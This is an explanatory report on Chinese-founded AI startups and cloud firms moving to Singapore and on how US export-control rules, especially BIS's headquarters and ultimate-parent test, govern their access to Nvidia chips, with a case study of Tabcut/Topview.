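# Chinese-origin AI and cloud companies that move to Singapore, and their access to export-controlled chips

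## How a Chinese company becomes a Singapore company, and what that has to do with chips

Since about 2020, a growing number of companies founded in mainland China have moved their headquarters or parent companies to Singapore, including the fashion retailer Shein and the video platform TikTok. Many of those that moved from 2024 onward are AI startups. In the same years, Singapore-registered cloud companies with Chinese roots have bought billions of dollars' worth of hardware from Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the chips used for AI. The US government restricts the sale of the best of these chips to China, so a lot of money and computing power can depend on whether a company counts as Chinese or Singaporean.

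### What a controlled chip is

Training a large AI model requires vast numbers of multiplications in parallel, which specialized chips do far faster than ordinary processors. A controlled chip is an advanced chip of this kind, or a server containing such chips, that needs a US license for sale to China and certain other buyers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls, has issued several rounds of rules on these chips since 2022. *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) describes the rules as particularly focused on keeping the chips from China and Chinese companies.

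The United States has changed its limits on chip sales to China more than once. Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20, to comply with them. *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* (Becher, 2025) recounts that the Trump administration halted sales of the H20 to China in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, which is stronger than the H20 but a generation behind Nvidia's best chip. BIS used to presume that it would deny license applications for such sales, but since January 15, 2026 it has reviewed them case by case. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* lists the conditions: proof of sufficient supply in the United States, third-party testing there, and checks on who the customer is and who will use the chips remotely.

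In July, US commerce official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of Nvidia's H200 chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong, despite US approvals (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). The first deliveries to the Chinese companies ByteDance and Tencent came in August and needed Chinese import licenses as well as American export licenses. Each company's US allowance was thought to be up to 100,000 chips, but most of those had to stay outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). By mid-November, Nvidia had stopped selling AI chips to China, even though the US had approved the sales (Bloomberg, 2026, *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval*). A company in Hangzhou that wants ten thousand of the best chips therefore cannot just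 order them, because both the US and China restrict the trade.

### Buying, buying through someone else, and renting

Outside China such a company has three ways to get at the chips.

A Chinese company that moves to Singapore can buy export-controlled chips in its own name only if its headquarters has really moved. Since November 2023, a buyer anywhere has needed a license if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in China, as Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* explains. Bloomberg's *China’s AI start-ups head to S'pore in bid for global growth*, a mid-2024 report, treats the ability to buy these chips as a main attraction of Singapore for AI founders.

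A Chinese company can stay in China and have a subsidiary or business partner abroad buy the servers and install them in, say, a Malaysian data center. Quartz (2026), drawing on reporting by Reuters, described a dispute in May 2026 over whether Chinese AI companies had acquired Nvidia's Blackwell chips, a newer generation than the H200, through overseas subsidiaries without the required licenses. A partner that the Chinese company does not own is in a different legal position from a subsidiary, so both companies have a reason to keep their ownership separate or make it look separate.

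A Chinese company can also rent chips that a cloud company owns and keeps in a data center abroad. Its engineers in China log in over the internet, run their training jobs and pay for the time. The chips don't enter China or change owners. For years, this let companies use processors they could not legally buy. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* (2026) describes this gap, which a 2026 US rule addresses.

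A company's ownership and headquarters are decisive when it buys chips, but for rentals the relevant fact is who uses them. A cloud company with entirely Singaporean ownership may still have only Chinese customers.

*AI企业出海（一）* (刘, 赵 and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the Chinese law firm Han Kun to corporate structures for AI companies going abroad, treats overseas computing as an ordinary part of expansion. It names Singapore and Malaysia as usual places for data centers because of cheap power and land, government support, location and local capital. It does not list export controls among the reasons, but a later part of the same series, *AI 企业出海（三）* (刘, 蒋 and colleagues, 2026), warns clients that US controls are reaching further into model training and the use of cloud computing.

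### Moving the company

A company redomiciles when it moves its legal home or headquarters to another country, usually by setting up a new foreign holding company to own the old business. *How to Move Your Company to Singapore* (Yee and Poh, 2020) describes the steps for foreign companies in general. For a Chinese founder, they are roughly as follows.

The founder first incorporates a new company in Singapore. Foreigners may own all of it, and it needs one director who lives there.

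The founder and investors then do a share swap, giving the Singapore company their shares in the Chinese company in exchange for new shares in the Singapore company. Their stakes stay the same size, but the Singapore company now owns the Chinese one. Nothing else has changed yet, and the engineers still work in the same office on the same code.

Next the Singapore company buys the business out of its new subsidiary. For an AI startup the assets that count are intellectual property: source code, trained models, data, trademarks. Contracts are slower. Where a contract carries duties as well as rights the other party has to consent, and some contracts forbid a transfer altogether. Office leases may simply end, sometimes with damages to pay. (A shorter version skips the share swap, and the new company buys the business directly.)

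The founder also has to decide which employees to dismiss, which to transfer to the new employer, and which of the transferred employees must move to Singapore. Singapore sets quotas for foreign workers, and dismissals must follow the labor law of the country the company is leaving. Once the business has moved and the debts are settled, the owners can either dissolve the old company or keep it.

The parent company of a Chinese startup is often not in Singapore. In the structure that 刘 and colleagues describe as most common, the founder owns a company in the British Virgin Islands, which holds shares in a Cayman Islands company that raises money from investors. The Cayman company has two branches below it. One is a Hong Kong company with the Chinese business under it, and the other handles business abroad and may run through Singapore or Dubai. The model developer MiniMax uses a similar structure.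 Its competitor Zhipu keeps a Chinese company at the top and owns its foreign operations as subsidiaries. A few very young startups run two parallel companies, one in China with yuan investors and one abroad with dollar investors. Neither owns shares in the other, and they have only the founder in common. This is cheap and flexible at first, but later every exchange of technology between the two has to be on arm's-length terms, and two boards compete for the founder's time and the intellectual property.

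The AI agent startup Manus fits the Cayman pattern. Its founders set up a Singapore company in 2023, and a Cayman company owns all of it, according to The Wire China's *Manus, Meta and a Deal* (2026). A "Singapore company" can thus be either the parent of a corporate group or one of its subsidiaries.

The company and its founder also face requirements in China. 李 and 肖 (2024), in *汉坤企业出海系列*, describe outbound-investment filings with the planning and commerce authorities, limits on technology exports, and the founder's own registration with the foreign-exchange authority. These requirements became stricter on July 1, 2026, when new State Council rules on outbound investment took effect. Zhong Lun's *中伦e简报* (2026) explains that under the new rules a company needs a license to transfer restricted technology abroad by posting engineers overseas, training people across the border or giving technical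 guidance from home. Sending engineers to Singapore can therefore count as exporting technology. The rules also cover individuals, and 于, 解 and 黄 (2026), in *当对外投资监管延伸至个人*, advise Chinese passport holders who have lived in Singapore for years that the rules may cover their companies there.

All this gives founders reasons to leave parts of the company in China. If the research team and the fundraising company are both there, the intellectual property starts out there with clear ownership, and 刘 and colleagues point out that moving or licensing it across the border can cause tax problems and ownership disputes. The old legal entity may stay as well. According to *Steering the Ship*, an account of the Manus case by the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun, Manus gradually dissolved its team in China but kept its Chinese entities registered. According to Morgan Lewis' *The Manus Decision* (2026), the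 original Chinese entity was dissolved. If two law firms disagree on such a basic fact about a well-known company, the details of less publicized moves are probably unclear too.

### The statutory transfer of registration

Singapore also has a legal procedure called re-domiciliation. Since October 11, 2017, a foreign company has been able to transfer its registration to Singapore, according to *Inward re-domiciliation regime in Singapore*, published by ACRA, the country's company registrar. The company remains the same legal person and keeps its contracts, debts and lawsuits. Only its place of registration changes, so there is no new company or share swap. ACRA's *Transferring a foreign entity's registration (re-domiciliation)* lists a fee of S$985 and a processing time of 40 working days. Once registered in Singapore, the company has 60 days to deregister at home.

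Most small startups will fail the size test. An applicant must meet two of three conditions: assets above S$10 million, yearly revenue above S$10 million, and more than 50 employees. A company with ten employees would therefore need to meet both financial conditions. Applicants must also be solvent, and the law of their home country must let companies move their registration abroad. In 2020, Yee and Poh named Hong Kong and the United Kingdom as places that did not allow this.

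Harneys' *Redomiciling your Cayman Islands company to Singapore* explains that the Cayman Islands allow the ordinary type of offshore company to transfer its registration to Singapore. A Chinese startup with a Cayman parent could therefore move just the parent and leave its Chinese subsidiaries as they were.

### Reasons other than chips

For many startups, chips are probably not the main reason to move to Singapore. Customers matter at least as much. North America accounted for 40.9 percent of worldwide in-app spending on generative AI in the first half of 2025, Europe for 26.8 percent and all of Asia for 17.1 percent, according to data from the analytics company Sensor Tower cited by 刘 and colleagues. A consultant told Bloomberg that 70 to 80 percent of Chinese software and AI startups target customers worldwide. Capital is the other big reason. According to the same Bloomberg report, raising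 money in China has become harder as the economy slows and global venture capital firms cut their exposure to the country.

Companies also move to Singapore to distance themselves from both the Chinese and American governments. Kerry Goh, who runs the investment firm Kamet Capital, told Reuters (Potkin, Kok and Fu, April 2026) that a Singapore base reassures foreign clients because they believe it puts the startup's intellectual property beyond Chinese and American control. Three days after the report, the Chinese government ordered Meta to undo its purchase of Manus, which casts some doubt on that belief. China's AI rules also push founders to leave, since companies there have had to register their algorithms before releasing consumer products. Singapore offers tax breaks on intellectual property and sometimes approves work passes within three days.

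How much chips matter compared with these other factors depends on the business. A startup that builds an application on another company's model needs little hardware of its own, while a company that trains models needs a lot, and a cloud company's main business is selling access to chips. Ang (2026) writes in *The ‘Singapore-washing’ strategy starts to unwind* that some Chinese AI founders now skip Singapore and set up in the United States from the start, to keep their access to venture money and advanced computers.

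### "Singapore-washing", and how many companies have moved

Critics use "Singapore-washing" to mean moving a Chinese company's legal home to Singapore so that others treat it as less Chinese. It is unclear who coined the term. VCCI's *Singapore-washing and China's sneaky trade practices*, apparently from 2023, already describes it as a common expression in private equity and asset management, so it may have started as trade slang. By February 2024 it was controversial, and Voice of America's *Critics* collected objections. In that article, the Singaporean economist Tan Khee Giap pointed out that American, European, Japanese and Korean companies also put regional headquarters in Singapore, and nobody accuses them of Singapore-washing.

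Tan has a point, and the term is also imprecise. The Lowy Institute's *Chipping away at controls* quotes a Financial Times definition covering any Chinese company that sets up a subsidiary or reincorporates in Singapore to reduce geopolitical risk and scrutiny. That includes both a startup whose whole staff has emigrated and Yuxiao Fund, an affiliate of a Chinese mining group. The Financial Times traced the fund, which had tried to win control of an Australian rare earths company, to a serviced office.

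Nobody has a proper count of the Chinese companies that have moved to Singapore. Reuters' *Chinese Firms Relocate to Singapore to Avoid Trade Tensions* (2025) reported in December that no official data exist on how many have their legal home there, and the government does not break down its public company statistics by country of origin. The commonly cited figure of 500 comes from a Financial Times report of late 2022. China Economic Review's *Chinese companies setting up in Singapore* summarizes that report as saying "as many as 500" companies had redomiciled or merely registered in the previous twelve months, while the VCCI article gives the same number as the total for "the last few years". For AI alone, the best clue comes from one adviser, Huang Lin, who told Potkin and colleagues of helping about 50 Chinese AI-related firms set up in Singapore since 2024. The true number must be higher,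 but any estimate of how much higher would be a guess.

### Five ties

A company's legal address settles little, so it is more useful to look at its actual links to China. The five that matter here are who owns the company, who runs it, where its engineers and code are, who its customers are, and where its hardware is.

Heronsong, an invented example, makes AI video software. Two engineers founded it in Hangzhou in 2023, and two years later they set up a Cayman parent company with a Singapore subsidiary. Heronsong has cut its customer and hardware ties to China. It closed its Chinese app and sells only in the United States and Japan, and it gave up its servers in Hangzhou and rents Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data center. Its ownership, management and engineering are still tied to China. The founders and a Shenzhen fund own 80 percent of the shares. The chief executive works from Hangzhou,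 while the Singapore office has only the resident director and three salespeople. Forty engineers in Hangzhou write the code and keep it there.

A customer in Ohio would see a Singapore supplier with no Chinese users or servers. An American export lawyer would worry about where the headquarters really is, while a Chinese official would look at the forty engineers in Hangzhou. Those engineers use the chips in Malaysia remotely every day, so the company's hardware is less separate from China than it seems.

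The venture investor Tan Yinglan told Potkin and colleagues that a move works only if the Chinese founder has no Chinese passport, the company has no engineers in China, and its revenue, data and headquarters are all outside China. Heronsong's engineers in China would be enough for it to fail this test. In *Global China, China-Shedding and Southeast Asia's Regulatory Challenge*, Kam (2026) proposes a longer checklist for governments that covers who finances a firm, who has informal influence over it and how it obtains its chips and cloud services.

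Anyone can see whether a company's app is on sale in China, and its job advertisements often show where its engineers are. Ownership ties are harder to check from outside. Singapore keeps a register of nominee shareholders, people who hold shares on someone else's behalf, but the Lowy Institute notes that it will not be public. A Cayman or British Virgin Islands company higher up the ownership chain can hide the real owner further.

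## The American rule on headquarters and parent companies

Since November 17, 2023, a Chinese company that moves to Singapore can buy controlled chips without a US license only if neither it nor its ultimate parent, the company at the top of its chain of ownership, is headquartered in China. Whether a company passes this test depends on what "headquartered" and "ultimate parent" mean, but BIS's guidance on the test does not define either term.

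### What the rule requires

BIS's first controls on AI chips, issued in October 2022, depended on where the chips were going. A seller needed a license to send them to China or Macau but not to Singapore, even if the buyer there belonged to a Chinese group. The group could then train the same models there as in China. BIS closed this gap a year later with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which describes the policy goal as limiting access to advanced computing by companies from the countries concerned. The trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg lists the headquarters test among the rule's measures against circumvention of the earlier controls.

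The rule covers Macau and the countries in Country Group D:5, a list of about twenty countries under a US arms embargo. China is on the list, and for export control purposes China includes Hong Kong, as the law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A company that moves its headquarters from Shenzhen to Hong Kong therefore remains subject to the rule.

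If a Beijing company's subsidiary in Singapore orders 500 Nvidia servers for a data center in Malaysia, the seller needs a license because the subsidiary's ultimate parent is in Beijing. This is true even if the subsidiary is incorporated in Singapore and pays from a Singapore bank account, and the servers never enter China. BIS will also presume that it should deny the license. Under the 2023 policy, according to Fenwick's *BIS Publishes New FAQs Related to Updated Advanced Computing/Supercomputing Rules*, BIS presumed that it would approve sales to ordinary buyers in a wider group of countries, including Saudi Arabia and Vietnam, but deny sales to Chinese-headquartered buyers there.

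Buying through a middleman does little to avoid the restrictions either. For chips made abroad with American technology, including Nvidia's best, the 2023 rule applies if any party to the transaction is headquartered in China, whether it is the purchaser, a company that handles the goods on the way, the final recipient or the end user.

BIS also used the test for chips just below the main performance threshold. Sellers could export these under a license exception, but they had to notify BIS first and wait up to 25 days if the buyer was headquartered in China, even if the buyer itself was located elsewhere. In a few cases the test helped a company. Until the end of 2025, a temporary license let factories in China assemble and test controlled chips for use outside China, provided that neither the factory's company nor its ultimate parent was headquartered in China. An American-owned plant in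 Suzhou, for example, could qualify.

BIS confirmed in *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) for “Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items”* (2023) that "worldwide" in these rules does not include the United States, because a delivery inside the country is not an export. The test would not stop a Chinese group's subsidiary from receiving the same 500 servers in Texas.

### The AI Diffusion Rule and a year of doubt

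In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which required a license to send advanced chips to any country. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, exporters had until May 15 to comply with most of it.

BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* required a license to export the more powerful chips to any destination, which made a separate rule for Chinese-headquartered buyers redundant. BIS therefore took the headquarters test for these chips out of a separate paragraph of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which BIS administers, and merged it into the new worldwide requirement. The 2023 provision on foreign-made chips had covered particular countries, plus buyers anywhere with a Chinese headquarters or parent. The corresponding line in the *AI Diffusion Rule* covers chips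 destined to "any location worldwide".

In May 2025, under President Trump, BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule's new compliance requirements. These clearly included the worldwide license requirement. The headquarters test was older, but it had become part of the worldwide requirement, so exporters could not tell whether BIS would still enforce it. Crowell & Moring, another law firm, attributes the uncertainty to the announcement, and Morrison Foerster describes a lack of clarity from then on. BIS had not moved the test for the weaker chips, so the uncertainty applied only to the more powerful ones, which BIS most wanted to keep from Chinese companies.

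There were some clues that the test had survived. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips* reports that, with the May announcement, BIS warned foreign companies that they might be put on the Entity List, the US trade blacklist, if they trained AI models for Chinese-headquartered parties and the models could support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. BIS was evidently still sorting companies by headquarters. But the warning was about training models, so a seller of servers could reasonably have wanted more direct evidence.

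### The H200 rule of January 2026

A better clue came on January 15, 2026, in BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The rule moved sales of Nvidia's H200 to China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. It covers chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. TPP measures computing power by multiplying the number of operations a chip can do per second by the bit length of those operations. AMD's MI325X also falls below both limits.

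The easier review applies only to exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. BIS kept the presumption of denial for Chinese-headquartered buyers anywhere else. So a Beijing company that wants H200s for a data center in Beijing gets a case-by-case review, while its Singapore subsidiary faces a presumption of denial for the same chips.

This looks backwards if the aim is to keep chips out of China, and BIS did not explain it when it set out the change. One possible reason is in the conditions. Total shipments of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the seller has shipped to customers in the United States. Chips that a Chinese group bought through Singapore would not count toward that limit, so a group could use its subsidiaries to get around it. (A presumption is not a ban. James reported that most of the H200s allowed to ByteDance and Tencent had to stay outside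 the mainland, so BIS may already have made exceptions.)

The January rule should have been strong evidence to doubtful exporters that the headquarters test still existed, because BIS can only presume denial of a license if the seller needs one.

### The guidance of May 31, 2026

Exporters kept asking whether BIS still enforced the 2023 license requirement for the more powerful chips when a Chinese-headquartered buyer was in a destination, such as Singapore, that had not itself triggered a license requirement before the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS answered yes in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). It had promised not to enforce what the AI Diffusion Rule added, but the headquarters test was older than that rule.

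The guidance came out just after a decision by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, and the two may be connected. According to Baker McKenzie (2026), the GAO found that BIS had put its non-enforcement policy into practice without first giving Congress and the head of the GAO the required notice. The law firm adds that this finding did not affect license requirements that predated the AI Diffusion Rule.

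BIS has the stronger legal argument. A decision not to enforce a rule does not repeal it, so the license requirement stayed in the EAR. An exporter could at most have hoped that BIS would ignore violations, and even that was hard to justify after January 2026. But BIS had itself merged the old test into the rule it then said it would not enforce, and it took a year to answer a yes-or-no question. An exporter who sold to a Chinese group's Singapore subsidiary in the summer of 2025 broke the rules as BIS reads them, but would have a decent case for leniency. The guidance refers to the procedure for voluntary self-disclosure, and Crowell & Moring advises companies with possible past violations to consider using it.

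BIS was more lenient with data centers that already had the chips. "Bona fide operators" whose other activities comply with the EAR may keep using, storing and servicing them until further notice. Baker McKenzie reads this as a partial exception to the general ban on dealing in goods known to have been exported illegally. BIS did not define "bona fide operator", and the firm thinks several kinds of company in the data center business might qualify. It also warns operators to recheck their obligations before taking on new customers, adding capacity or changing their services.

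In June, some exporters wondered whether the guidance covered only the chips themselves. BIS answered in *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) that it also covers computers and other products that contain the chips. This matters because cloud companies mostly buy whole servers.

### What "headquartered" and "ultimate parent" mean

In its 2023 rule, BIS asked the public to comment on how to define companies headquartered in China or with an ultimate parent there, and on whether sellers could get the information they needed to identify such companies. Its December 2023 answers and May 2026 guidance use the phrase without defining it, and its June answer is only about products. BIS's November 2026 rule on rented computing also uses the phrase, and it amends part 772 of the EAR, which contains the definitions, so a company that needs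 to apply the test now should check there first.

A company's headquarters could mean the place where it is registered, the address it gives as its head office, or the place where its top managers actually work. BIS cannot have meant the place of registration, because that would make the test almost useless. The Cayman parent of a company like MiniMax would be headquartered in the Cayman Islands, and any of its subsidiaries outside China could buy chips freely. The stated address is nearly as easy to exploit, because anyone can rent an office in Singapore and list it as a head office. The place where top managers work fits the purpose of the rule best, but it is the hardest for a seller to check.

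"Ultimate parent" is just as vague. It suggests a company that owns most of another, but BIS has not set a percentage or said whether an investment fund can be a parent. BIS's wording elsewhere suggests that the term does not cover every kind of influence. The January 2026 rule bars the laboratories that test chips before export from being "under the control of" a company that is headquartered in a D:5 country or has an ultimate parent there. BIS probably would not have needed to mention control if having an ultimate parent already covered it.

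Lawyers nevertheless tell sellers to check more than the wording requires. Crowell & Moring recommends identifying a customer's ultimate beneficial owners, the people who own the company through any intermediaries. In its November rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), BIS expects data centers and chip exporters to check customers for any direct or indirect ownership or control from D:5 countries or Macau. A company can therefore pass the headquarters test and still find that nobody will sell to it.

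### Four companies

BIS does not analyze the kinds of corporate structure that Chinese founders use in Singapore in its guidance and answers, so the results below are inferences from the wording. They cover only the headquarters test. Since November 19, 2026, sellers have also needed a license to send advanced chips to Singapore for almost any buyer without an American headquarters or parent.

A seller needs a license to supply controlled chips to a Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing company, even if the subsidiary has Singaporean directors, its own customers and its own profits. Adding a Cayman company at the top of the group doesn't remove this requirement as long as the people who run the group work in Beijing.

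**A Singapore parent with its engineers in China.** The location of a company's engineers does not determine where it is headquartered. If the chief executive, the finance team and the board all work in Singapore, the company has a good argument that it needs no license, even if all its programmers are in Hangzhou. Heronsong, the invented video startup, would have a much weaker argument. Its chief executive works from Hangzhou and its Cayman parent presumably has no staff, so a careful seller would treat it as a Chinese company.

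A company managed from Singapore may still face restrictions if its engineers work for a Chinese subsidiary, as they usually do. The rule covers any entity that is headquartered in China or whose ultimate parent is. A subsidiary registered in Hangzhou and run from there is arguably headquartered in China, whoever owns it. If that subsidiary is the real end user of the chips, the seller may need a license. It is unclear whether engineers who log in to servers in Malaysia make their employer an end user of the hardware. Before November 2026, companies could usually treat such remote use as outside the rules.

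**A Singapore company owned by Chinese founders who live in Singapore** passes the American test most easily. The test is about where companies have their headquarters, and BIS does not mention the nationality of owners or managers. If the founders own their shares directly, there is no parent company to examine. If they hold them through a British Virgin Islands company that they run from Singapore, the result should be the same. This is more lenient than the standard of the investor Tan Yinglan, who thinks a move only works if the founder has no Chinese passport. The weak point is evidence that the founders run the company from Singapore. A founder who has an apartment there but spends most of the year in Hangzhou may be running the company from Hangzhou.

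When Chinese funds own most of a Singapore company whose managers all work in Singapore, whether a seller needs a license depends on how the shares are divided. If a single Beijing fund owns 60 percent, it looks like a parent company, and a prudent seller would apply for a license, although the fund could argue that it is only a passive investor. If three unrelated Chinese funds own 25, 20 and 15 percent, Chinese investors still own 60 percent in total, but no fund has a majority. BIS's guidance contains no instruction to add the stakes together. Under its wording, the Singapore company itself is then at the top of the ownership chain, and the seller needs no license.

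The biggest gap in the test is probably that a group of Chinese investors can own most of a company, and may be able to influence it, without any of them being its ultimate parent.

### The 50 percent rule

People often confuse the headquarters test with a separate rule for companies on the Entity List, under which BIS does add stakes together. A seller needs a license to supply a listed company with anything the EAR covers, and BIS usually refuses to grant one. Traditionally, a listing did not automatically extend to a company's separately incorporated subsidiaries, so a listed company could buy through an unlisted subsidiary.

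On September 30, 2025, BIS published the Affiliates Rule to stop this. If one or more listed companies own at least 50 percent of another company, directly or indirectly, that company automatically faces the same restrictions as its owners (Federal Register, 2025). For example, if one listed company owns 30 percent of a Singapore startup and another owns 20 percent, the rule covers the startup.

The restrictions also pass down a chain of ownership. If a listed company owns half of a holding company, and the holding company owns half of a startup, both the holding company and the startup are restricted, even though the listed company's share of the startup is only a quarter. A seller who doesn't know who owns a customer has to find out or get a license, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Adopts 50% ‘Affiliates’ Rule Across Entity List*.

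The Affiliates Rule covers more items than the headquarters test because it applies to everything subject to the EAR, including ordinary laptops. It is narrower in that it applies only if an owner is on a US restricted list, so a Chinese fund that is on no such list can own all of a Singapore company without triggering it.

The rule was in force for less than six weeks. BIS suspended it on November 10, 2025 as part of a US-China trade deal. Egan, Fisch and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year* that the rule would return automatically a year later unless BIS acted, and advised companies to use the time to find out who owned their customers.

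Suspending the Affiliates Rule has a limited effect on sales of advanced chips. A Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing company on the Entity List can again buy ordinary American goods if the subsidiary isn't on the list itself, but it still fails the headquarters test, so nobody may sell it controlled chips without a license. The Affiliates Rule would matter more for companies that pass the headquarters test, such as a joint venture run from Singapore in which two Chinese companies on the Entity List each own 25 percent, and for subsidiaries of a company on the list that is itself based in Singapore, as Megaspeed is.

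The suspension was due to end on November 9, 2026. Four days earlier, BIS filed *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), which extends it through January 10, 2027. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) treated the extension as part of the trade truce between the two countries. China also extended its own suspensions by two months, according to Ma's *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures* (2026), a report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Those suspensions cover tariffs, port fees and export controls on 16 American entities. Unless BIS extends the suspension again, the Affiliates Rule will come back into force in January.

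## Tabcut and the startups that moved in 2024

Wu Cunsong and Chen Binghui founded Tabcut in Hangzhou in June 2022 to make software for merchants who sell through TikTok. Its products are an analytics service for short videos, a video-making tool, and lifelike AI presenters for live shopping broadcasts.

The founders soon had trouble raising money. Wu told Bloomberg in 2024 that Chinese venture capital firms demanded financial and operating details for months before making a decision. In late 2023 Tabcut raised $5.6 million from Kamet Capital, a Singapore firm that invests for wealthy families. It moved its global headquarters to Singapore in March 2024 and released a test version of an AI video generator for users worldwide.

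Wu said Tabcut moved because capital was scarce in China. Bloomberg's reporters added that Tabcut could buy Nvidia's latest chips in Singapore, an advantage they called equally crucial for an AI startup. They did not quote Wu on this point.

The founders' video business is now called Topview. EMIS's *Topview Pte. Ltd. (Singapore)* (2025) dates Topview's Singapore company to January 23, 2024, about two months before Tabcut's move. The chief executive is Jensen Wu, and Momentum Works' *TikTok Shop in the U.S. achieves explosive growth in 2024* (2025) also names him as chief executive and co-founder of Tabcut. He is almost certainly Wu Cunsong, since the surname, job and investor all match. Topview's other founder, Albert Chen, is probably Chen Binghui.

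Topview's Chinese origins are easy to miss in its publicity. The announcement of its 2025 funding round, which appeared as China Daily's *Kamet Capital Leads Exclusive Series A Investment in AI Avatar Pioneer TopView* (2025), says the company launched in Singapore in 2024 and its founders came from "one of Asia's top 5 tech giants". It contains no obvious falsehood, but it omits Hangzhou and the name of the tech giant, Alibaba, so a customer who read it would not learn that the business began in China. DealStreetAsia's *Kamet Capital leads SG AI startup TopView's Series A round* accordingly presents Topview as a Singapore startup founded in 2024. A Singapore government directory, IMDA (2025), dates its founding to 2022.

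### Tabcut's five ties to China

**Ownership.** Kamet was the only investor in the 2025 round. Crowdfund Insider's *Singapore’s Kamet Capital Invests $8.4m in AI Avatar Platform TopView* (2025) puts Topview's value at about $30.7 million. The new shares would be about 27 percent of the company if that figure includes the new money, and about 21 percent if it doesn't. Kamet may own more because of its 2023 investment. The founders presumably hold much of the rest, but the funding announcement does not name the other shareholders or mention the original Hangzhou business. Topview's Singapore company could own that business, or the two could be separate companies with the same founders.

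**Management.** Wu belongs to a Singapore government program for experienced founders, which suggests he spends at least some time there, but he also has an office in Hangzhou. The head of Momentum Works, a Singapore consultancy, mentions regular visits to the Hangzhou office in the firm's podcast *How AI humans are killing marketing*, apparently from early 2025. The other host calls Singapore the first stop in the overseas expansion of Wu's company, and Wu accepts the description, although it is an odd way to describe a new headquarters.

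Some of the technical work probably still happens in Hangzhou. Wu praised the city's subsidies and Zhejiang University's graduates on the podcast, and Tabcut's head of data, Denny Deng, gave a talk on Alibaba's campus there in January 2025, but neither fact proves where the programmers work. These accounts don't include a headcount for either city or the name of the company that owns the code.

Kerry Goh, who runs Kamet, told Reuters that Topview's clients are not Chinese and that the product is not available in China. But the funding announcement lists two Chinese companies, ANTA and Anker, as clients, along with L'Oréal. Goh may have meant that Topview does not serve the market inside China. Tabcut's customers are cross-border merchants on TikTok, and many of them are probably Chinese exporters too. They sell mainly to foreigners, above all to Americans, who bought $15.1 billion of goods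 through TikTok Shop in 2025, according to TechNode Global.

**Hardware.** Where Tabcut's computing takes place is unknown. Wu has talked about the AI models the company pays for, but not about servers.

Tabcut has moved its fundraising and official headquarters, but still runs at least part of its operation from Hangzhou. If Wu runs the company from Singapore, there is a good case that it passes the American headquarters test. The investor Tan Yinglan has a stricter test, which rules out any engineers in China. Tabcut would fail that test if any programmers work in the Hangzhou office.

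The business has survived the move. Wu was still commenting on the TikTok market as Tabcut's chief executive in February 2026. The company says Topview's recurring revenue grew more than 50 percent a month after it released the second version of its platform.

### The other startups

Bloomberg's 2024 report describes two more companies, and neither is an example of a startup that moved to get chips. Jianfeng Lu left Nanjing for Singapore in 2019, three years before the first US controls on AI chips, to found Wiz, which sells customer-service bots in Latin America, Southeast Asia and North Africa. Lu never sold in China, so he had no customers there to give up. Other founders now ask him for advice, and by 2024 his online group for Chinese entrepreneurs who wanted to relocate had 425 members.

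Climind, which builds language models for people who work on companies' environmental and social policies, was about to move its team of ten from Hong Kong to Singapore, where its chief technology officer already lived. Since Hong Kong counts as China under the chip rules, the move could have changed the company's legal access to chips. But the founders told Bloomberg they were attracted by state funding, political stability, access to global markets and simpler compliance.

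The companies in the 2026 Reuters report have moved in different ways. Plaud, which makes AI note-taking devices, has expanded into Singapore but kept its base elsewhere. *Both U.S. and Chinese AI firms are setting up shop in Singapore* (Ang, 2026) describes it as a San Francisco company that went from no employees in Singapore to almost a hundred in about a year. It plans to have 150 by the end of 2026.

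MiroMind, an AI startup owned by the Shanda group, left China and opened offices in Singapore, Japan and the United States. Chinese authorities then told it not to send talent abroad, according to a Washington Post report that Potkin and colleagues cite. They also report a travel ban on the founders of Manus. Such orders can matter more than any American rule to startups whose main asset is a research team, because the company can move without being able to take its best people. An executive at the data company Bright Data told Ang that some of its Chinese customers open Singapore offices and hire locally because their researchers cannot leave China without informing the government.

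Some founders keep bases in both China and Singapore. Whale, which sells AI tools to retailers, has a China headquarters in Hangzhou and a global base in Singapore, according to NBC DFW. A chip seller would have to decide which one counts as the company's headquarters under BIS rules.

### Who has actually bought chips?

Press accounts often confuse being allowed to buy Nvidia's best chips with having bought them, and moving to Singapore does not by itself allow a startup to buy them. In *Singapore Emerges as Global Launchpad for Chinese AI Startups Amid Explosive Growth*, zhangxinyue (2025) writes that Singapore has "no U.S. chip restrictions" and names Tabcut and Wiz among the companies it has attracted. The claim about restrictions was wrong when the article appeared, because the headquarters test also applied in Singapore. Tabcut could buy the chips without a license only if its headquarters,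 and that of any parent company, had really left China.

Neither Bloomberg nor Reuters reports that any of the startups they profile has bought or rented an export-controlled chip.

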